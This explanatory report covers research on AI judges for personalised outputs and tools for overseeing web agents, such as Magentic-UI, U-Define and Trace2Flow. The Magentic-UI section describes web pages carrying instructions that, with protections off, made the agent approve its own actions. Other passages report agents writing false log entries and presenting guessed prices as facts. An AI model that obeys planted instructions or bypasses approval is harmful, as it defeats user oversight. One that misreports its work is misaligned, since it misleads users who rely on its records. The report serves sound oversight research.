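Other tools make established tests available to people who can't program. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluation software requires coding and a complicated installation, which excludes many of the experts and compliance officers responsible for overseeing AI systems. Their tool runs in a web browser once someone has set it up on a server, and it includes ready-made measures, such as whether the documents supplied to a model support its answer. That check could expose an invented lease clause if the landlord supplied the lease, but it would not measure whether a reminder was too harsh.

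Lucas and colleagues also warn that many evaluation tools send the texts they test to outside companies. Their own tool can calculate some measures without sending texts out, but its AI judges still use outside services. Letters to tenants may mention unpaid rent, illness or family trouble, so the landlord should remove such details, as well as names, before testing the letters with any online model.

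For a handful of letters, two browser windows and a written list of criteria are enough. Automatic checks become worthwhile when there are more outputs than a person can read. The letting agency could write a simple program to check that every letter contains a date, but it would need an AI judge to check tone. It would first have to find out whether the judge's ratings predict the agency's own.

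## Whether an AI judge can stand in for the user

If an AI judge had the letting agency's standards, it could check every letter, pass the ones the staff would approve and hold back the rest, so nobody would have to read the good ones. It might even infer those standards from letters the staff had already written, so they wouldn't have to write the standards down. Researchers have built judges that start from a profile of the user, the user's past behaviour, or a list of criteria learned from that behaviour.

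### Learning criteria from someone's past writing

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a language model to write the list of criteria. For someone who reviews books on Amazon, their method, PARL, works like this:

1. The model reads up to ten of the person's latest reviews and proposes criteria that each cover one thing. Two invented examples are "opens with a verdict" and "never gives away the ending".
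2. The program checks each criterion against the same reviews and keeps it only if they all meet it.
3. During training, the program takes another review by the same person and five AI-written versions of it, and scores each by how well it meets the criteria. The model earns more reward the further the real review scores above the AI versions.
4. After training, the model writes criteria for other people, and a larger model uses them to judge new texts.

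The main part of the reward multiplies together one factor for each AI version:

factor = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (R − A)))

where R is the real review's score and A is the AI version's score, both between 0 and 1. If the real review scores 0.9 and all five AI versions score 0.8, each factor is about 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If one AI version scores 1 instead, its factor drops to 0.12 and the product to 0.07. One convincing imitation therefore costs the model most of its reward, which pushes it to find criteria that set the person apart from all five.

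Qiu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when the real review met the criteria it had written. The model then wrote criteria so general that every real review met them, and so did every AI review written without any information about the person.

With the full reward, the model wrote about four or five criteria per person. This is how often texts met all of them:

| | Person's own text | Best AI imitation | AI text written without the person's history |
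|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The judge was good at rejecting generic text, but it could barely tell a person's own writing from the best imitation. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary AI judge the same history and asked it to score each text from 1 to 5. On Reddit posts, that judge scored some generic texts higher than the person's own.

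The right answer in these tests was always the text the person wrote. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they were happy with the imitations, so a 90.5% pass rate could mean that the judge was too lenient or that the imitations were good. People who ask an AI for help may also want something unlike their own writing. A landlord who writes rambling letters might be happy with a short one, but a judge trained this way could reject it because it doesn't resemble the landlord's own letters.

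### Tests in which the preference is known

Other researchers test judges on answers that are already labeled. The judge in *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) first lists what any good answer to a question should do. It then reorders and adds to the list to suit a particular user, and scores answers against the revised list. In one example, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. On 200 questions like this, each with four possible answers, the judge picked the right one 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the language model it used.

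In that test, though, the judge had been told the preference and only had to pick the best of four answers. Deciding whether a single answer is good enough is harder. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same judge on a small model and a different set of tests, and it rejected 26% of the good answers and accepted 25% of the bad ones.

Li and colleagues try to improve such judges by checking their criteria. A model looks for unnecessary criteria by trying to write an acceptable answer that breaks one. For the landlord's letters, it might write a longer letter that explains a deduction from the deposit, which would show that "short" was too strict. The model looks for missing criteria by trying to write a bad answer that meets every criterion on the list. A polite, accurate-looking letter that cites an invented clause would show that the list needed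 a rule about lease terms.

This reduced wrong rejections to 13%, but the judge still accepted 29% of the bad answers. An AI model also decides which test answers are acceptable, so the check can miss a criterion that this model doesn't recognise. And the method draws some of its criteria from a reference answer, which someone checking a new letter usually wouldn't have.

### What 21 researchers disliked

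*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), a study with real users, gives a less favourable picture. It introduces MyScholarQA, a deep research agent that writes personalised reports. The agent reads papers the user has chosen and writes a profile of the user's interests and working style. When the user asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic, and the user decides which to keep.

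The researchers first tested it in the usual way, with invented users and an AI judge. The judge found that 97% of the statements in the profiles were consistent with the papers they cited, and the reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures.

They then paid 21 computer science researchers, all familiar with deep research tools, to use it for 90 minutes each. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own. They thought aloud while correcting their profile, choosing among the proposals and rating the reports. They made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied 73% of the time.

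One of the researchers then read the judgements and sorted the reasons for dissatisfaction. Of the complaints about profiles, 28% were about terms or details that didn't fit the person's field, and 18% were about claims that were true of only some of their papers. The most common complaint about the proposals, at 44%, was that they would narrow the report too much. Of the complaints about reports, 38% were that the text was too vague, 25% were about its format, and only 10% were about factual or citation errors.

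Balepur and colleagues say their earlier tests missed all nine of the most common problems, though one of these, reports that ignored part of a proposal, is close to something those tests measured. Most of the others depend on what the particular user wanted. For example, an invented user can't complain that a report is too vague for them.

The problems people reported with profiles can also affect a judge that uses them. If a profile says that a researcher always prefers large experiments, when only two of their five papers used them, the judge will apply that mistake to every report.

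### A judge that always says yes

The researchers next tested whether AI judges could predict the complaints when told what to look for. For each common problem, they matched every output a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked. Four AI judges received the information the user had seen, a description of the problem, and six worked examples, then predicted whether the user had been satisfied. None did better than always guessing "satisfied".

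Suppose a user liked 20 of 30 outputs and disliked the other 10. A judge that labels every output "satisfied" is right 67% of the time without using any information about the user, but it misses all 10 outputs the user disliked. An AI judge's score of 67% on these outputs is therefore no evidence that it can predict what the user wants.

Changing the number of examples or leaving out the descriptions of the problems didn't help. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or judge might do better, and suggest training judges on more data from real users. Some of the problems had only about 50 examples, so a judge could have been slightly better than the baseline without the test showing it.

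Few researchers make this kind of comparison. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalised language models from a leading 2025 conference and found that only two had tested a system with the people it was personalised for. Only ten had checked whether their AI judges were reliable.

### Auditing a system by one's own values

People can disagree about AI decisions that affect others, such as which comments to remove from a website. An AI judge trained on everyone's combined ratings will tend to match the majority's views. A judge trained on one person's ratings can at least show where that person disagrees with the system.

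IndieLabel, a tool presented by Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, uses predictions in this way. It lets people without technical training examine Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is and that news sites have used to flag or reject comments. An audit has four steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set includes extra comments near the borderline.
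2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how this user would rate thousands of other comments. It draws on the individual ratings in Perspective API's own training data, so it can learn from people whose ratings resemble the user's.
3. The user picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective API's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments in question, selects those that show a real problem, and writes a report for the developer.

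The predictions can be wrong, especially for someone whose views are unlike those of any earlier rater. But a wrong prediction does limited harm, because the user reads the comments before reporting anything. Wrongly predicting agreement is more dangerous, since the user may then never look at those comments.

In a test of IndieLabel, seventeen people without technical training found problems with Perspective API that experts had already reported, and others that had received less attention. For example, it was too lenient on veiled hate and too strict on slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

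Participants also disagreed with one another. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a split over a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it removed wherever it appeared. A more accurate model of each person would make this disagreement clearer, but the developer would still have to choose a rule.

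The study was done before most people used chatbots, and it covers software that only gives a score. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version that sends users' reports to a database of AI flaws. They pointed out that in 2020, ordinary users found that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white faces, although Twitter had apparently tested it for bias and found none.

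*Vipera* (2025) applies user-set criteria to image generators. In its user study, participants explored how Stable Diffusion XL behaves, added criteria for labelling its images, and wrote down what they found. Someone checking pictures of doctors could add "apparent age" as a criterion and see which ages the system tends to show. The full version also includes AI support for the audit, which could help people who don't know where to start but could also steer them towards problems the AI can recognise.

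### Sorting outputs for a person to read

IndieLabel shows how an imperfect judge can be useful by pointing people to what they should read. The letting agency could use a judge to choose which letters its staff read. Suppose it writes 200 letters, 20 of which the staff would reject, and the judge has the error rates that Li and colleagues measured. The judge would hold back about 37 letters for the staff to read, 14 bad and 23 good. If the staff instead read 37 letters chosen at random, they would expect to find about four bad ones.

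This judge would agree with the staff on about 85% of the letters. That is less than the 90% agreement from simply accepting every letter, but the judge still saves a lot of reading. The four judges in the MyScholarQA study might therefore be of some use for sorting. We can't tell from their accuracy alone, because accuracy combines missed problems with false alarms.

The main drawback is that the judge accepts six bad letters, which may also be the hardest to find by other means. If a model writes that a lease bans dogs because many leases do, a judge built on the same model may accept the claim for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues mostly used models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, to write the imitations, propose the criteria and apply them, but didn't measure whether this led to shared errors. A judge from another developer might share fewer errors, though giving the judge the lease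 would help more with the mistake about dogs.

A new user also gives the judge little to learn from. With two past reviews, the best imitations met PARL's criteria slightly more often than the real reviews did. With five, the real reviews met them more often, but by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points with ten. The landlord's five letters would therefore be too few.

PARL also assumes that a person's preferences stay the same, but people's standards can change as they grade. A judge could learn from the landlord's first letters to prefer short ones, just before the landlord decides that deductions need explaining.

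AI explanations can make people accept more wrong answers, so the staff could decide about a letter before reading the judge's reasons.

### How good the judge would have to be

The agency needs to know how many of the accepted letters are bad before it can leave them unread. Reading them is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that one letter in ten is bad, that reading a letter takes two minutes and always reveals a problem, and that the judge holds back 13% of the good letters. If a bad letter wastes 30 minutes, for example, the staff can leave accepted letters unread when fewer than one in 15 is bad.

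| Cost of sending a bad letter | Share of bad letters the judge must catch | Overall agreement with the staff | Bad letters needed to test this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 44% | 82.7% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 93% | 87.6% | 45 |
| 16 hours | 98% | 88.1% | 180 |

The last column shows roughly how many bad letters the judge would have to catch, without missing any, for the agency to be 95% confident that the judge meets the standard.

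No single agreement figure is enough to justify delegation. Between the second and third rows, the time lost to a mistake quadruples, but the required agreement rises by only half a percentage point. The agency should check what share of the bad letters the judge catches. If a clumsy phrase takes half an hour to fix, a judge that catches half of the bad letters is good enough. If a mistake takes four hours, the judge has to catch at least 93%, and the judge Li and colleagues tested caught only about 71%.

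For letters where a mistake would do the most harm, proving that the judge is good enough may take more work than the judge would save. Finding 180 bad letters would mean grading about 1,800, and some of the staff's standards would probably change during the grading. The agency should keep reading every letter about eviction or unpaid rent, and use the judge only to decide which to read first. The same applies where the main harm from a mistake is something other than lost time, as with diet advice for a teenager recovering from anorexia.

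The staff's own consistency also limits what a test can show. If they regraded the same letters a month later and changed their minds about one in ten, a judge could disagree with their first grades that often without being worse than they are. The agency could measure the staff's consistency by having them regrade a few dozen letters before it spends time improving the judge.

Once the agency stops reading some letters, it should still check a random sample of those the judge accepts. Otherwise it will hear about the judge's mistakes only when a tenant complains. If the staff read 50 accepted letters and find no bad ones, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% are bad. That is reassuring if a mistake wastes half an hour, but not if it wastes two days.

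## Reviewing the work of an agent that took many steps

The letting agency's staff could read a letter before anyone sent it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser. It could write the letter, look up the tenant's address and send it. The staff would then have more to check, and they couldn't take back a letter sent to the wrong person.

An agent also has more chances to make a mistake in a long task. If it gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete about two-thirds of its tasks correctly (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

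An agent's result may not show that a step went wrong. In one study, people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Suppose, with invented prices, that the passes cost $320 in total and that day tickets cost $40 for each of the two adults, $30 for the older child and nothing for the younger one. Day tickets for four visits would cost $440, so the passes save $120. If the agent can't find the older child's price and guesses $20, it will report a saving of $80, which is wrong but looks plausible.

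Users can try to agree on the steps in advance, which Terry and colleagues call process alignment. They can also check the work while the agent is doing it, or afterwards.

### Where Magentic-UI lets the user step in

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, present a research prototype from Microsoft for overseeing an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can get involved at four points:

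1. Before starting, the agent may ask about an unclear request. It then shows a plan as a list of steps in plain English, which the user can edit and has to accept. Someone asking about the aquarium could add "use the official website".
2. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser, pause it, and take over the mouse and keyboard. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to try everything else first.
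3. Before some actions, the agent needs the user's approval. The developers sorted actions into three groups. Uploading a file always counts as irreversible, so the system asks. Scrolling never does, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask.
4. At the end, the user gets an answer and any files the agent made. They can look through its actions and screenshots, or ask follow-up questions.

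Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help from a user improves an agent's results by having a language model play the user. The agent completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, when it worked alone, and 51.9% when it worked with a simulated user who had a human-written method for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, although the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. A little well-informed help can therefore help an agent complete many more tasks, but people who delegate a task often don't have a correct method for it. The test also didn't measure whether a real user would spot a mistake in a finished answer.

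On a benchmark of website tasks, failed runs took a median of 237 seconds, compared with 114 for successful ones. A user could check results more carefully when they took unusually long, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

The researchers also tried to trick the agent in 24 ways, for instance with fake update messages and with web pages that contained instructions for it. None of these attempts worked with the normal protections on. With the protections off, instructions on a web page could make the agent log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval step protects users only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

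### What twelve users checked

Twelve people who already knew something about agents used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once, so they couldn't watch everything. Four checked a result only if something in it looked wrong. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't look into them. One of these three said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing the agent take aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

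In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) scored the results of what appear to be the same sessions, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 | The user had added two side dishes. The log listed three items, but the basket held two. |
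| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll through the site's appetiser section. |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent guessed the child's ticket price. |

The person with the pizza order read the log and believed it, but should have checked the basket instead. Opening it would have taken seconds and shown that an item was missing.

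In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent guessed the child's price. Only three of those users noticed, and none of them then got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people caught this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". That may well be true for someone choosing what to cook. But the participant could decide this only because they knew a recipe was missing, and someone who believed the agent had found "all" the recipes would not have known there was anything to decide.

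All 12 participants worked for a large technology company. People with less technical experience might check differently, but there is little reason to expect them to catch more.

### Rules that must hold and preferences that can bend

If a long piece of work is hard for people to check, a computer could check some of it for them. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for plans such as holiday itineraries. Users sort their requirements into hard rules, which a plan must never break, and soft preferences, which it should follow if possible.

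In the paper's main scenario, a parent plans a trip to Venice with two children, Bob and Susan. Suppose the parent enters the hard rule "Bob and Susan must both wear life jackets whenever they are on the water" and the soft preference "keep a relaxed pace". U-Define handles the hard rule like this:

1. A language model translates the rule into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. The result would be something like G(on_water → bob_jacket ∧ susan_jacket). G means "at every point in the plan", the arrow means "if so, then", and ∧ means "and".
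2. The system translates the formula back into plain English. If it doesn't match what the parent meant, they can delete the rule and enter it again.
3. A language model writes three itineraries and translates each one into a series of states that a computer can check.
4. A model checker, a program that tests every state against the rule, lists any violations. The itineraries with the fewest violations appear first.

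An invented itinerary might contain these states:

| Activity | On the water? | Bob's jacket? | Susan's jacket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday: visit a museum | No | No | No |
| Saturday: kayak tour with life jackets for both children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sunday: rowing lesson with a life jacket for Bob | Yes | Yes | No |

The model checker would report a violation on Sunday, and the parent could ask for a new plan. An AI judge handles the soft preference by rating how relaxed the itinerary's pace is, from one to five stars, and explaining the rating.

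The model checker always applies the formula correctly, but the formula itself may be wrong. If the language model leaves out Susan and writes G(on_water → bob_jacket), Sunday's rowing lesson will pass. The parent could catch this in step 2 if the English version mentions only Bob. But a language model writes that version too, instead of fixed rules like the ones that turn code into steps for spreadsheet users, so it could hide the mistake by writing "the children".

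Errors like this happened in practice. One hard rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking, but the translation required only a snack at some point. Lee and colleagues compared the translations of 36 rules, including this one, with versions written by hand. The translations were 83% similar on average, but this figure measures how closely the characters match, so a wrong translation can still score high. For example, deleting a "not" sign from a 20-character formula would reverse its meaning but leave it 95% similar.

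Other mistakes can cause problems for a computer even if a human reader would understand what was meant. In 13 cases, the translation used the wrong name for something, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" instead of "mom_takes_battery_charger". If the rule and the itinerary use different names for the same thing, the model checker can't connect them.

The translation of the itinerary can also be wrong, and the parent isn't asked to confirm it. Even if both translations are right, the check covers only what the plan contains, so it won't show whether the kayak company has a jacket in Susan's size.

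Twelve members of the public tried four versions of U-Define: one with both kinds of requirement, two with only one kind each, and one with neither. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the version with neither, and needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. They didn't rate it significantly better than the version with only soft preferences, though they again needed fewer corrections. The study measured people's impressions and didn't count how many of the final plans broke a rule.

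Each check of the hard rules took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting. Half the participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected it to enforce these rules strictly. One called it a "deal breaker" when the system kept missing a single rule.

The star ratings for soft preferences were less useful. One participant's plan got five stars even though it broke hard rules, and another participant said they could judge whether a plan met their preferences by reading it.

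Six professionals, including a construction manager and an accountant, also used U-Define for planning tasks from their own work. They relied mainly on hard rules, but U-Define's logic couldn't express many of these, such as "stay within a $3500 budget", because they needed arithmetic or calendar dates. The professionals also struggled to remember all the rules they normally follow without thinking. For one of them, the system interpreted "one year" as 12 months, when she meant a nine-month academic year.

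### How often to ask for approval

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, so the user may want to approve some actions. Magentic-UI's users agreed that the agent should ask before paying for something. Half of them thought it shouldn't need permission to put an item in a basket, while two wanted it to ask more often than strictly necessary. Some found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

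The cost model from the start of the report helps explain these preferences. Suppose an action is wrong 2% of the time, and the user needs 10 seconds to review it and catches 80% of mistakes. Asking for approval saves time only if a mistake would take more than 10 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 625 seconds, or about ten minutes, to fix. Taking a pizza out of a basket is much quicker, but getting a refund for the wrong flight may take longer.

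If the agent asks so often that people stop reading and catch only 10% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 83 minutes, assuming they still take 10 seconds. Needless requests can therefore make the important ones less effective, though Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure whether people approved actions without reading them. But if an agent waits until the end to ask, errors can build up and take more work to fix, according to research cited in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

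*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. In that comparison, the choice of method had more effect on how often users were exposed to problematic actions than on their ability to correct those actions.

Requiring a user's approval doesn't guarantee that they check the work either. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the published evidence on a question. The user has to approve the search terms before the system looks for papers, then choose which papers to include, and check the report before exporting it.

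Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues interpret as a willingness to accept the output unchecked. Another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

About a third of the participants said they would skip the check that the system was built around. This is only what they said after brief use. Nobody completed a full review, and the study didn't observe whether people checked anything. Someone might also trust a summary and still check it before publishing under their own name. The study didn't measure how accurate the reports were either, so it can't show how much of this trust was misplaced.

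Islam and colleagues compare their checkpoints to cognitive forcing functions, but users can pass each one with a single confirmation. They suggest requiring more of users where a mistake would do the most harm, for instance by making them open a cited source before they accept a conclusion. Lighter confirmations would be enough elsewhere. They haven't tested this, but opening the source would at least put the evidence in front of the user.

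### Reading the record of a run

Most agents keep a log of their actions. A reviewer can use a full log to trace many errors, but it is tiring to read. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents after they finish, points out that logs also include failed clicks and searches that led nowhere. A summary is shorter, but users can verify it only by going back to what the agent did, and even a log entry can be false, as the pizza order showed.

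Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter records. Twelve technology workers, eight of them from the earlier study, used each one to judge three finished tasks:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

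When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. These figures are only a rough guide, because each design came with different tasks and some may have been easier. People took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the other two.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the ticket page and calculated a total without showing that it guessed a price in between. People liked the list of assumptions because it showed them choices they hadn't known about. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand, so an agent listing its own assumptions might do worse. The researchers also ticked a requirement if the log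 recorded it as met, even when the agent hadn't met it.

The researchers then built a new interface around the specification and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than they were without the new interface. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few people, but the pattern suggests that how quickly or confidently people use such a tool is a poor measure of how well it works.

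Wu and colleagues had better results with a diagram. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns the log of a finished task into a graph of connected steps. The user can click a step to see its input and output, and can run it again. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks such as screening CVs and sorting customer reviews. Each task contained a mistake, either because the request had left something out or because the agent hadn't followed it. People understood the work better and found more of the mistakes with the graph than without it.

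This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor result for flowcharts, because Trace2Flow's users could open each step and inspect the data. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Someone screening CVs, for example, could compare the request, the step that scored the candidates and the final spreadsheet. But since every task contained a mistake, the study can't show whether the graph would also make people reject good work.

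### Choosing between the plan, the process and the result

| What the user checks | Cost | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Usually low. Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three benchmarks. | A missing requirement or an unsuitable source | Problems the agent meets later, and steps it doesn't follow |
| Single actions | One interruption per request | An unwanted payment or message | A wrong fact from an earlier step |
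| Record of the process | High for a full log, lower for a summary | A guessed price or a skipped step | False log entries, and sources the agent never opened |
| Result | Low if the user can inspect it directly, but otherwise it may mean redoing the task | A wrong item in a basket or a missing file | A plausible number based on a bad step |

Checking only an agent's plan is risky, though tempting because plans are quick to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who review an agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent will follow the plan. But Mozannar and colleagues often found that their agent did more within a step than the plan described. A plan also can't cover a problem that nobody has met yet, such as a missing ticket price.

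The best check depends on the task. For the pizza, opening the basket is enough. For the tuna recipes, the file shows only what the agent found and the log shows only where it looked, so the user needs to check the site's appetiser section themselves. One participant in the study of shorter records similarly said that people shown an agent's citations can check only the path the agent took.

The aquarium question needs more than one check. The user can specify the official website in the plan, and can find the guessed price and the question of residency in a list of the agent's assumptions. The user can then look up the child's ticket on the aquarium's website. But the aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. The agent can't choose the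 right calculation unless the family says when they plan to go.
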